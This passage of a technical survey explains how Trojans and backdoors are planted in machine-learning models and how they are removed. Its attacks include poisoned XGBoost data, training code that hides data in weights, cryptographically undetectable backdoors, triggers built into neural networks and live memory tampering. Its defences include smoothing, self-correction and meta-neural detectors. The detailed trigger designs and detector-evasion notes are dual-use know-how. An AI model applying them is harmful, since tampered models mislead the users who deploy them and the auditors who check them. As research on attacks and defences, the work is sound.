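Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, planted triggers in XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. The attacker first trains a neural network on the data and uses it to find one set of changes that pushes records towards the label he wants. He then makes these changes to a small share of the training records, gives them that label, and lets the victim train XGBoost with unaltered code. On five data sets, with 1 percent of the records poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's label in about 94 to 100 percent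 of cases. Accuracy on clean records fell by at most about 0.6 percentage points, on a bank marketing data set.

In the credit-card data, 99.8 percent of transactions belong to one class, so a high success rate for that class means little unless the test excludes records already in it. The careful search for a trigger may have been unnecessary for XGBoost. Tajalli and colleagues also tested a trigger made of random valid values, and with 2 percent poisoning it succeeded in at least 99.7 percent of cases on all five data sets.

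Attackers can also use poisoned data against newer models for tables. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that receive labelled example records at prediction time and use them to make predictions. The attacker hides the link between trigger and label in those examples, so the attack doesn't require changing the stored weights or the code.

### Altered training code that hides data

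Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, altered the software that trains a linear model. Their attacker supplies a machine-learning library, or sells a training program in an online marketplace, and the victim runs it on private data. The attacker can't watch the run, and the code can't send anything out, so the altered software hides some of the training data in the model itself. The attacker later obtains the finished model or gets permission to query it.

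The attack is meant to leak data, not to produce a false label when triggered. The prediction code is unmodified, and the victim's records get roughly the same labels as an ordinary model would give them. The experiments are still relevant to code-level Trojans because they show that altered software can produce a linear model that passes the usual accuracy test.

The experiments with linear models used support vector machines and logistic regression on two text collections. The 20 Newsgroups models sort internet posts into 20 categories and have 2.6 million weights. The IMDB models separate positive from negative film reviews and have 300,000 weights.

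In the simplest method, the software trains a model normally and then overwrites the last 22 of the 32 bits in each weight with compressed and encrypted training data. For 20 Newsgroups, this hid about 57 million bits, or 7 megabytes, equivalent to 70 percent of the training data. The attacker could recover all the hidden data without error. Accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points for the support vector machine, which is within the random variation of training, and fell by 0.11 points for logistic regression.

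A model can lose more than two-thirds of its bits and still work because, in the standard 32-bit format, the ten bits that remain store each number's sign, its rough size and one further binary digit. In the spam filter, the weight of 1.2 could become anything from 1 to 1.5, the weight of 0.8 anything from 0.75 to 1, and the offset anything from −2 to −1.5. The message (2, 1) would score between 0.75 and 2.5, so the filter would still classify it as spam. Only messages with scores near zero could be classified differently. However, the filter's three numbers could hold only 66 bits of leaked data, about eight letters of text, so this kind of leak needs a model with many weights.

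Two other methods added a term to the training loss. One term made the weights correlate with the secret data, and the other made their signs encode it. The fourth method added synthetic documents to the training data, with labels that encoded the secret. The attacker could then submit the same documents to the trained model and read the secret from its predictions, without seeing the weights.

The table gives Song and colleagues' results for the linear models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, first for the support vector machine and then for logistic regression. In the last three rows, "documents" means the first 100 words of each document, and recovery was not always exact.

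| Method | Hidden in 20 Newsgroups models | Change in accuracy | Hidden in IMDB models | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the last bits | 57.2 million bits | +0.02 / −0.11 | 6.6 million bits | −0.01 / −0.17 |
| Weights that follow the secret | about 1,300 documents | −0.16 / −0.16 | about 150 documents | −0.66 / −1.15 |
| Signs that spell the secret (stronger setting) | 1,530 documents | −0.09 / −0.31 | 180 documents | −1.05 / −1.21 |
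| Synthetic documents (smaller setting) | 26 documents | −0.07 / −0.45 | 14 documents | −0.31 / −0.58 |

The fourth method most resembles a trigger. The software trained the 20 Newsgroups models on about 11,000 synthetic documents, roughly as many as the real ones, and the support vector machine then returned the labels chosen for them almost without error. A linear model with enough weights can therefore learn thousands of arbitrary answers alongside its proper task. This is data poisoning by the software, so the victim can supply clean data and still get a poisoned model, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack on neural networks. An attacker could presumably use the same method to make a nonsense word a trigger in a spam filter. Song and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest that later work could examine providers who deliberately make models easier to evade.

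Song and colleagues also point out that a victim could replace the last bits of every weight with random noise, which would destroy anything hidden by the first method without harming the model. Data hidden by the other methods is harder to remove. They warn that someone who reads the code may not recognise the attack, because legitimate training programs often add an error term or synthetic data, but they did not test this on human reviewers. An extra condition in prediction code might be easier to recognise, since a linear model needs only a sum and a comparison with zero to make a prediction.

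### No test of altered prediction code

No published experiment appears to have replaced a linear model's prediction code with a triggered version and measured how often people or tests detect it. The attack itself hardly needs a demonstration, because its effect follows from the code. Evidence about detection is missing, such as how many reviewers would notice the trigger condition in a real library or how often organisations recompute their models' scores.

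The accuracy figures from the other experiments can't fill this gap, because Liao and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and the poisoning studies all put the hidden behaviour or data into the model's parameters. Changes to the parameters can affect ordinary predictions, whereas a condition in the prediction code would not.

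## What mathematical proofs say about hidden triggers

A proof about a Trojan can cover every test of a given kind, including tests nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold, while experiments cover only the tests that researchers run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves results of this sort for two main constructions. One adds a check to a classifier's prediction code, and the other tampers with the random numbers used to train a particular kind of linear model.

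In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company may have a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it, and it could sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service.

In their definition, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One trains the classifier and produces a key, and the other uses the key to turn a record x into a nearby record x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

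### Signatures and indistinguishability

A *digital signature* is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the signing key private and publishes the verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check that a signature belongs to a given message, but only the holder of the signing key can feasibly produce one. In the strong version that Goldwasser and colleagues use, forgery remains infeasible even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many messages of their choice.

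Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them.

*Computational indistinguishability* makes "no efficient test can tell" precise. Suppose a tester receives a model, which is either clean or tampered with, and has to say which. The tester's advantage is

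|P(answers "tampered" when it is) − P(answers "tampered" when it is not)|.

Tampered and clean models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A tester that answers "tampered" for 51 percent of the tampered models and 50 percent of the clean ones has an advantage of 0.01. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, a security parameter that sets the length of the keys. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of n. The models can still differ, and a tester with unlimited time might find the difference by trying every key.

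Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability for two levels of access to the model. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient tester can detect it by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient tester can detect it even with the complete description of the trained model, including its weights.

### A signature as the trigger

The first version uses no cryptography. The program splits the numbers in a record into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or an even number of non-negative values. If all n results match a secret pattern, the program gives the answer the attacker chose. A given record matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, yet the attacker can make any record match by changing the sign of at most one value per group. But the pattern is in the program, so anyone who reads the code can use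 the trigger too.

A signature removes this weakness. The altered classifier treats each record as three parts: a bit y that stands for the answer the attacker wants, a stretch σ long enough to hold a signature, and the rest of the record, w. If h is the original classifier, the altered one computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y);
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

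Suppose the lender from the earlier examples also receives a scan of each applicant's payslip. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and the attacker can store it in the last bit of each of 512 pixels, changing each pixel's brightness by at most one step out of 256. One more pixel holds y. The unaltered program refuses the applicant with an income of 30,417 and two missed payments. The attacker sets y to "approve", signs the rest of the application together with y, and writes the signature into the scan. The altered program verifies the signature and approves the loan.

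None of this depends on how h works. It can be a linear model, a decision tree or the rule that assigns a new record to the nearest centroid. The attacker also doesn't need the training data.

Black-box tests fail because the clean and backdoored programs give the same answer to every record that lacks a valid signature. A tester who found a difference would have forged a signature, so any efficient test that worked would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. This holds whether testers submit random inputs or choose each one based on earlier answers. Without the signing key, even people who can read the code can't find an input on which the programs differ.

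Seeing a triggered record doesn't help an outsider make new ones, because a signature fits only the record it was made for. If another applicant copies the 512 bits into his own scan, w is different and the check fails. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. To prove it, they point out that an outsider could put his own verification key into the program and generate as many triggered records as he liked, so he learns nothing from the genuine ones that he couldn't learn from his own. He can still resubmit a triggered record he has seen, but their definition doesn't count that as a new one.

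However, the trigger fails if the lender compresses or resizes the scan, because the signature no longer matches. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile.

### What a reader of the code can find

Anyone who reads the loan program with the trigger 417 learns the trigger. If the program checks for a signature instead, the reader finds only the verification key and can't set off the Trojan. But the reader can still see that the program verifies a signature and lets the result override the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this check, and they concede that someone who has the model may be able to work out that it contains a backdoor. A reader who deletes the check gets the original classifier back.

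Response times could also reveal the Trojan, since verifying a signature takes far longer than adding up the three terms of the lender's score. The proof doesn't cover timing, because it assumes a black-box tester who sees only the program's answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the check as a shallow neural network that might blend into a larger one, but they could not prove that it would escape a white-box test. For this purpose, later researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting a program to hide its workings. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the method as still impractical. An obfuscated program would itself be suspicious in a spam filter that needs only a weighted sum.

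### Tampering with random features

To get a backdoor that survives a white-box test, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to *random Fourier features*, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. An ordinary linear classifier can only separate records with a flat boundary. This method lets it draw curved ones, by first passing each record x through m randomly chosen waves:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

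The program draws each entry of gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training leaves these numbers fixed and sets the weights wᵢ of a linear classifier that takes the waves φᵢ(x) as inputs. The label is the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

The attacker changes only how the gᵢ are drawn. He picks a secret key k, a list of numbers that is as long as a record and mostly zeros. He then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. The rest of the training runs exactly as prescribed, on the client's own data.

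To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds k to a record. A cosine wave repeats after every whole unit, so moving along it by a half-integer reverses its sign:

φᵢ(x + k) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + 2πgᵢ·k) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the feature is cos(36°), or 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 1.5, adding the key k changes the feature to cos(576°), or −0.81. The key flips the sign of every feature in this way. Since the classifier has no separate offset, its total score also changes sign, whatever weights the training produced.

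A trigger in an ordinary linear model shifts every score by the same amount, which is why the nonsense word failed to get the worst spam past the filter. Adding k instead roughly reverses the sign of each score, turning 6.1 into about −6.1 and 0.5 into about −0.5.

The reversal is only approximate, which matters for records near the boundary. If each of the m features misses its target by at most ε and the weight vector has length 1, the new score can be off by up to √m·ε. The proof therefore assumes that scores don't come too close to zero, and the attacker has to hit the half-integers precisely enough.

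### The assumption behind it

The tampered numbers have a pattern in only one direction. Measured along k, the gᵢ bunch into evenly spaced bands, which is why the distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". Measured along any direction perpendicular to k, they follow the usual bell curve. Anyone who has k can see the bands immediately, but an auditor without it has to find that one direction among a vast number.

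The guarantee holds only if the bands are hard to spot, an assumption known as the hardness of *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE). Bruna, Regev and colleagues showed in 2021 that an efficient method for spotting the bands would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

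Under this assumption, an auditor who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. But the auditor doesn't get the program that drew the numbers. This makes sense in the bank example, because the company keeps its training program to itself. If the attacker instead distributes an altered library that the bank runs on its own computers, the bank has the sampling code. A reviewer could then find the code-level Trojan by seeing that the code doesn't draw from an ordinary bell curve, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The resulting model would still have a weight-level backdoor that, under the assumption, no efficient test could find.

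To keep the provider from rigging the random draw, the client could also supply the random numbers, demand proof that the provider drew them properly, or have several servers generate them together, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. Proving that a whole training run was correct takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself. Such a proof also helps only when the client knows which algorithm should run, and many clients pay the provider to choose one. If the algorithm is fixed, the client can do a simpler check by picking the starting value of the random number generator and repeating the draw with a clean copy of the code.

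The random-feature trigger is also easy to copy. The difference between a record before and after the change is k, so anyone who obtains both versions of one record can use k to trigger the backdoor with any other record.

### A working version

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the random-feature backdoor could be built with ordinary tools. They built it with two standard Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software.

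The main model had 1,200 random features and was trained on 6,000 records of 64 numbers each. The key changed ten of the numbers in a record. The model labelled 68.8 percent of clean records correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a model without the backdoor. Adding the key reversed 86.9 percent of the predictions, well below the rate given by the theorem.

The cause was a setting that allowed gᵢ·k to miss the half-integers by up to 0.1. With 1,200 features, the error term is √1,200 × 0.1, or about 3.5, which is too large for many scores. When Collins and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the term fell to about 0.035 and the key reversed at least 99.8 percent of the predictions.

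They then applied six statistical tests, three to the random numbers and three to the model's behaviour. None found a significant difference from a clean model. The tests also found no difference between two clean models, which Collins and colleagues treat as evidence that the tests were sound. This comparison shows that the tests didn't raise false alarms, but not that they could have caught a badly made backdoor. Running the tests on a badly made backdoor would have been more informative.

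A random false key reversed 48.9 percent of the predictions. If false keys were about as large as the real one, a random change would work about half the time, so an attacker who could submit several variants of a record might not need a backdoor. The real key makes success nearly certain on the first attempt.

Collins and colleagues caution that their theorem's guarantee holds as the dimensions grow, and that nothing shows the hidden direction to be hard to find in records of 64 or 128 numbers. They didn't test an opponent who adapts each query to earlier answers. They also point out that logs of submitted records might expose the attacker, since the same offset k would appear in otherwise unrelated records. Adding k also has to leave a record that still makes sense, which rules out many tables because a value such as a count of missed payments can't become 2.7.

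### Whether it works with any algorithm

Popular accounts have conflated the two results. *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* quotes one of the researchers as saying that developers could bias a model "in a way that is completely undetectable", and describes backdoors "in any model". Each phrase accurately describes one of the constructions, but the 2022 paper does not prove that every model can be given a completely undetectable backdoor. The signature check works with any classifier, but a reader of the code can see it. Tampered random features go undetected in an audit of the finished model, but the proof covers only that method and, under a different assumption, a similar one for neural networks with one layer of random units.

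The result for "any classifier" holds only if the record has room for a signature. An email or a scan has enough room, but a record of only an income and a number of missed payments does not, because a few spare digits can't hold 512 bits. The theorems also cover only classifiers and other predictors that take one record at a time, so they don't apply to k-means run over a whole data set, as in Geigel's attack.

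For some classical learners, white-box undetectability is impossible. Least-squares regression makes no random draws, and as long as no feature duplicates the others, the training data determine a single correct set of weights. An auditor who has the data can refit the model and will notice if the weights differ. The random-feature backdoor works because honest training also produces a large table of arbitrary-looking numbers, with no correct values to check them against.

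Newer results extend the idea to larger neural networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers pre-trained models, whose weights don't follow a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee for deep networks, that no test can find the backdoor however long it runs. Neither result makes a tampered linear regression harder to detect.

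### Smoothing a suspect model

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose to blur the suspect model h. Instead of evaluating it at x alone, the user adds random noise of size σ to x several times and averages the results. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − x′‖,

so two records that are close together can't get very different scores, however the attacker built h.

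The noise reduces accuracy. Under the theorem's conditions, the average error can grow by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of features and L measures how steeply the true answer changes from one record to the next. The key in the main model of Collins and colleagues has a length of 2√10, or about 6.3. To guarantee that adding it changes the score by no more than 0.5, σ would have to be about 49. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, noise of that size would obscure them. An attacker who knows σ can also use a larger trigger.

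*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) raises a further objection, using the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with a secret list of favoured people. The attacker can falsify the answer for a favoured person's record and for every record near it, so averaging nearby answers also gives a false answer. This affects so few records that the overall accuracy hardly changes.

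### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One method queries the suspect model on records far from the one in question. It builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed value but gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels the u. All three calls are right about 61 percent of the time, so the most common result over many choices of u is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

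The same approach works when the true answer is close to a linear function of the record. Suppose the correct delivery price is 10a + 5b for a parcel with features (a, b), and a Trojan makes the program quote 0 instead of 30 for the parcel (2, 2). The user draws two other parcels on a straight line with it, such as (4, 3) and (6, 4), and the program quotes 55 and 80. Each step along the line adds 25, so one step back from 55 gives the correct price of 30. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median, which discards the occasional result based on a false quote.

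The points are hard to choose because the user knows only that the program is right about most ordinary records, so each point, on its own, must be distributed like an ordinary record. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that suitable pairs of points can be drawn when the records are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes.

The calculation magnifies small errors. If the program had quoted 56 and 79, the result would have been 33, so two errors of 1 would have become an error of 3. With n features the magnification is proportional to n, because in many dimensions the two random points tend to lie close together and far from the target. To guarantee an answer within δ, the method needs nearly all the correct answers to lie within δ/(20n) of a linear function, and the program's answers must be about as accurate. For 100 features and a tolerance of 1,000 dollars, δ/(20n)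 is 50 cents. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the user has some correctly labelled records, an improved version reduces the magnification to about n^0.9. It also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

For a polynomial of degree d, the user samples d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. This allows for a program that is badly wrong on fewer than one record in 20d, but errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of features. With ten features and degree 2, that factor is about 1,600, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

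Another result applies to models with yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. The user queries the suspect model only to find out which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, trusted data, so the resulting model does not depend on the attacker's choices. For trees whose depth is about the logarithm of the number of features, n, the suspect model's error rate must be on the order of 1/n², or roughly one in 10,000 for 100 features.

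All of these guarantees hold however the attacker built the program, but they depend on what the true answers look like. Users can easily check the program's accuracy on a sample of labelled records. They usually have to assume that the true relationship is nearly linear, and few real tables have evenly spread records. The linear and polynomial methods also need numerical answers such as prices, so they don't work for a program that outputs only "approve" or "refuse".

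When the conditions hold, these methods work against altered code as well as altered weights. In the parcel example, the program never receives the record (2, 2), so a trigger in that record can't set off a false price or any other payload. But the proofs assume that the suspect model is a fixed function, so they don't cover a program whose output depends on earlier queries or the date.

A user with enough data may prefer to refit a simple linear model. Refitting requires at least as many labelled records as there are features, whereas the basic linear method needs labelled records only for the accuracy check.

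### Access and code review

Like Geigel's procedure, both constructions in the 2022 paper start with an attacker who already controls the training or the prediction code. The proofs don't show how often attackers gain that control.

Proofs also can't show whether a code review would find a trigger. The white-box tester in the theorem is an algorithm that examines a finished model. A human reviewer may also have the source code and a record of who changed it, and may wonder why a spam filter needs a signature library. But a visible signature check can't protect anyone unless someone reads the code, and the survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that most practitioners would not. The survey also didn't measure how many of the others would recognise a signature check.

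## How code-level Trojans differ from backdoors in neural-network weights

An attacker who controls a program's code can plant a trigger by adding a condition, but one who controls only a neural network's weights has to make the network itself respond to the trigger. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this to a network that someone else had already trained and published.

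### Building a trigger into a finished network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. The attacker downloads a trained network, such as one that recognises faces, and doesn't need access to its training data or training process.

The attacker first chooses a shape and position for the trigger, such as a small square or a logo near the edge of the picture. He then picks a neuron in a middle layer that has strong connections to the layer before, and adjusts the pixels inside the shape to make that neuron's value as high as he can. The resulting pixel values depend on the network's existing weights. In the face-recognition network, this adjustment raised one neuron's value from 0 to 107.

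Next, the attacker makes substitute training data. For each person the network can recognise, he starts with an average face and adjusts its pixels until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. The images rarely look like the real people, but they work as training examples.

Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers using each picture twice, once without the trigger and with its correct label, and once with the trigger and the label of the person he wants to impersonate. This strengthens the connection between the chosen neuron and the target label, and adjusts other weights so that the network still labels faces without the trigger correctly. He then publishes the altered weights, which run in the same unmodified program as the originals.

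Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five networks. Four were classifiers for faces, speech, age and sentence sentiment. They lost between 0.2 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and returned the attacker's label in 91 to 100 percent of cases when the original test data contained the trigger. The fifth network steered a simulated car. Its error stayed at 0.018 on ordinary roads but rose to 0.393 when a billboard with the trigger came into view, and the car ran off the track.

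Attacking the sentiment and driving networks took less than two hours each on a laptop. The researchers' timings for the face network add up to about 3.6 days, although they claim the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex network.

Someone who writes a condition into prediction code has none of the difficulties that an attacker faces in designing a trigger for a neural network. In experiments with faces, a trigger designed to excite the output neuron directly worked on only 19 percent of the original faces, compared with 100 percent for one designed to excite a neuron in a middle layer. A logo chosen in advance also did badly, because it affected many neurons weakly and none strongly. In another test, a solid trigger worked on 99 percent of faces and a 70 percent transparent one on 36 percent.

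### The two kinds compared

| | Code-level Trojan | Weight-level backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the behaviour is stored | In the training or prediction code | In the learned parameters |
| Access the attacker needs | Write access to the code or to a channel that distributes it | Control of training data or training, or write access to the finished model |
| How complex the trigger can be | Any condition a program can compute, including exact values, dates and properties of a whole data set | Only patterns the model can represent and, if the attacker uses training, learn |
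| Whether the payload can reach beyond predictions | Yes, as far as the program's permissions allow | No, unless other code decodes the weights or acts on the predictions |
| What inspection can read | The condition and the action, if the reviewer has the source | Numbers, which are easy to interpret in a small linear model and very hard in a large network |
| Which copies are affected | Every installation of the altered version, whatever model it runs | Every copy of the altered model, whatever program runs it, and sometimes models derived from it |

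An example from *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how triggers in code can be more complex than those in neural-network weights. A program could add up all the pixel values in an image, divide by a fixed number N, and return "cat" whenever the remainder equals a secret value. Code can do this in one line, but a network would probably struggle to learn the rule because making one pixel slightly brighter changes the remainder. However, about one ordinary image in N would set off the trigger by chance. A larger N would make this rarer but may force the attacker to change the image more.

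A weight-level backdoor can cause physical harm if a machine acts on its predictions, as the simulated car did, but it can't read a file or open a network connection on its own. Geigel's 2013 network is only a partial exception, since its weights were useless without altered code to decode them. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes conventional Trojans as mainly a way to steal private information, and neural-network Trojans as a way to produce the output the attacker wants. A Trojan in the code of a clustering library could steal information or manipulate the output.

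Inspection can also give clearer evidence of intent when the Trojan is in the code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, found that networks often develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker. A network might, for example, learn to associate cows with grass. A trigger found in the weights may therefore be an accident of training. A line of code that approves every application with an income ending in 417 is much harder to explain as an accident.

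*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) ranks code tampering as the backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because it alters a shared code repository. This ranking reflects the reviewers' judgement rather than a count of victims. A popular network can also spread widely. In a survey of 400 people by Liu, Li and colleagues, 94.5 percent had used deep-learning models from the internet or other third parties.

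### Retraining, moving the parameters and reinstalling

A user can retrain a suspect model from scratch or *fine-tune* it. Training from scratch with clean data and clean code replaces every weight, which removes any weight-level backdoor. Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights on a small set of clean data. It takes less computation, and users of large networks often don't have the resources to do more.

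How well fine-tuning works against a backdoor depends on both the attack and the network. *MergeGuard* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar, 2025) tested it against several backdoors, including the 2018 attack. On a convolutional network, fine-tuning cut that attack's success rate from 99.98 to 15.16 percent. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network that splits a picture into patches, the rate stayed at 100 percent. But fine-tuning the same kind of transformer cut the success rate of a different backdoor, triggered by a slight warping of the image, from 84.7 to 0.7 percent.

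The backdoor can survive fine-tuning because the network already does well on clean data, so further training tends to change its weights little. In a linear model, the backdoor weight may not change at all. If clean mail never contains the nonsense word to which the altered spam filter gives a weight of −3, that feature is always zero, and fine-tuning without a penalty on large weights leaves the −3 unchanged. Refitting the filter with all weights starting at zero would remove it.

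Neither kind of retraining removes a Trojan from the code. If the lender from the earlier examples refits its model on clean loan records, the extra test in the prediction code will still approve an applicant whose income is 30,417. If the Trojan is in the training code, refitting runs it again and may produce another set of tampered parameters.

If a Trojan is in the prediction code, moving the parameters to clean code removes it. The lender can copy its two weights and its offset into an independently written program, which will calculate a score of −1.9583 for the applicant with two missed payments and refuse the loan. The lender should copy only the numbers, because a model file might also contain code.

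A weight-level backdoor is copied with the weights, and some of it can survive when the user replaces part of the network. Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained the last two layers of their altered age-recognition network to recognise gender instead. On ordinary faces, the new network was 76.2 percent accurate, compared with 76.7 percent for one derived from the clean original. On faces with the trigger, its accuracy was 56.0 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for the clean version. The new network no longer had the attacker's chosen label, so the trigger could cause mistakes but not select a particular result.

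Reinstalling the library replaces altered code with clean code, but it doesn't repair parameters that the altered code has already produced. Unaltered k-means code gives centroids of 2 and 11 for the six parcels in the first example. Suppose altered training code saves 5 and 11 instead. After the reinstall, the clean prediction code loads these centroids and puts a 7 kg parcel in the light group, because 7 is closer to 5 than to 11. With the correct centroids, the parcel would be in the heavy group.

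Here, however, further training with clean code repairs the saved model at once. Starting from centres at 5 and 11, a clean k-means program assigns the three light parcels to one centre and the three heavy ones to the other, then moves the centres back to 2 and 11. But the user has to know that the saved model needs refitting. Reinstalling the software also can't undo anything else the payload did, such as copying files or changing database records.

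### Attacks that combine code and weights

Some attacks begin in one place and leave their lasting change in another. The altered loss code of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov puts its backdoor in the trained weights, without any change to the optimiser (the code that updates the weights) or the network's architecture. It calculates

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor + α₂ℓ_evasion,

where the three terms measure the error on the ordinary task, the error on the trigger task and, optionally, how visible the backdoor would be to known detectors. Since the attacker works blind, he can't choose good values for the α's in advance. The code therefore computes them during training, from the direction in which each term is pushing the weights.

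A reviewer who examines the code before training can find the attack, but one who examines a clean copy of the code later has only the weights as evidence. The attack's extra calculations slow training, which could be a clue while it is running. To limit the delay, the altered code can run them only once the network has nearly finished learning.

An attacker can also alter the network's architecture, the description of its layers and how they connect. The LoneNeuron attack by Liu, Li and colleagues adds a single neuron after the first layer of an image network, which takes seven lines in a definition of roughly 100 to 300 lines. The neuron reads 32 bits from that layer's output and compares them with a secret pattern. If all 32 match, it changes the values sent to the next layer so that the network outputs the attacker's chosen label. The chance of an unrelated image matching is about 1 in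 4.3 billion. On the image networks tested, the trigger always worked and accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. In a speech-recognition network, the attack changed about three-quarters of the targeted words.

This change sits in the model's definition and in the weights of the added neuron. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that it survives fine-tuning because users usually freeze the first layer. Reinstalling the machine-learning library doesn't remove it either if the definition comes with the model. Loading the remaining weights into a clean definition, which lacks the added neuron, should remove the attack. Training the altered network from scratch would probably also erase the secret pattern, which is stored as weights.

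A tampered compiler could add a Trojan that would be missed even by someone who checked both the source code and the weights. A compiler translates source code, or the description of a network, into instructions for a processor, and a tampered one could insert an extra condition during translation. The Trojan would be in the compiled program, and the compiler could add it again the next time it compiled one. Reinstalling the same compiled file would not remove the Trojan, but rebuilding the program with a clean compiler would. This method would work as well for k-means as for a neural network.

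*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Costales, Mao and colleagues, describes an attack that alters a model's weights in the memory of a running program. The attacker must already have broken into the machine and may need administrator rights. Beforehand, the attacker retrains a copy of the model on data that includes the trigger, changing only a limited number of weights in each layer, those that respond most strongly to this data. This limit makes the attack harder to notice, because some of the models are as large as 184 megabytes and sending a whole set of new weights might alert a system that monitors network traffic.

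One of the models classifies PDF files as malicious or harmless using 135 features, such as the length of the title. The trigger is an author field of length 5 together with an image count of two, both ordinary values. The attack thus also works on tables of features, and it could presumably overwrite the lender's weights or a set of centroids in the same way.

The altered weights exist only in memory, so the stored model and the library can both pass inspection while the running copy gives false answers. Restarting the program from the clean file removes the change, but an attacker who still has access to the machine can make it again. Other copies of the model are unaffected.

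### Why neural detectors do not carry over to clustering

Researchers have built many detectors for Trojans in neural networks. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained one network to recognise whether another contains a Trojan. The defender needs a small set of clean data for the same task as the network being checked. In the main experiments, this set was 2 percent of the size of the full training set. The defender uses it to train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 networks containing Trojans with a wide variety of random triggers.

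The defender then gives every network the same ten inputs and joins the outputs into one list per network. For a task with ten labels, each list has 100 numbers. The detector learns to distinguish the lists of clean networks from those of Trojaned ones, while training also adjusts the ten inputs to make the difference clearer. To check a suspect network, the defender submits the ten inputs and passes the resulting list to the detector, without needing to see the weights.

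Xu and colleagues measured the detector's performance as the probability that it gives a random Trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. The detector averaged 97 percent across nine combinations of data and attack. On two image collections, it achieved 99.99 and 98.87 percent against the 2018 attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues, which its training had not included. An attacker who knew the detector's parameters could always evade it, but a version with secret random parameters still averaged about 90 percent against attackers who tried to adapt.

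This approach works because a network whose weights store a trigger also tends to respond slightly differently to other inputs, and the ten adjusted inputs bring out this difference. A Trojan in prediction code can leave the responses to all other inputs unchanged. In that case, unless one of the ten inputs contains the trigger, the original and altered programs produce the same list, so no detector can use it to tell them apart. The same is true when the altered program runs a neural network.

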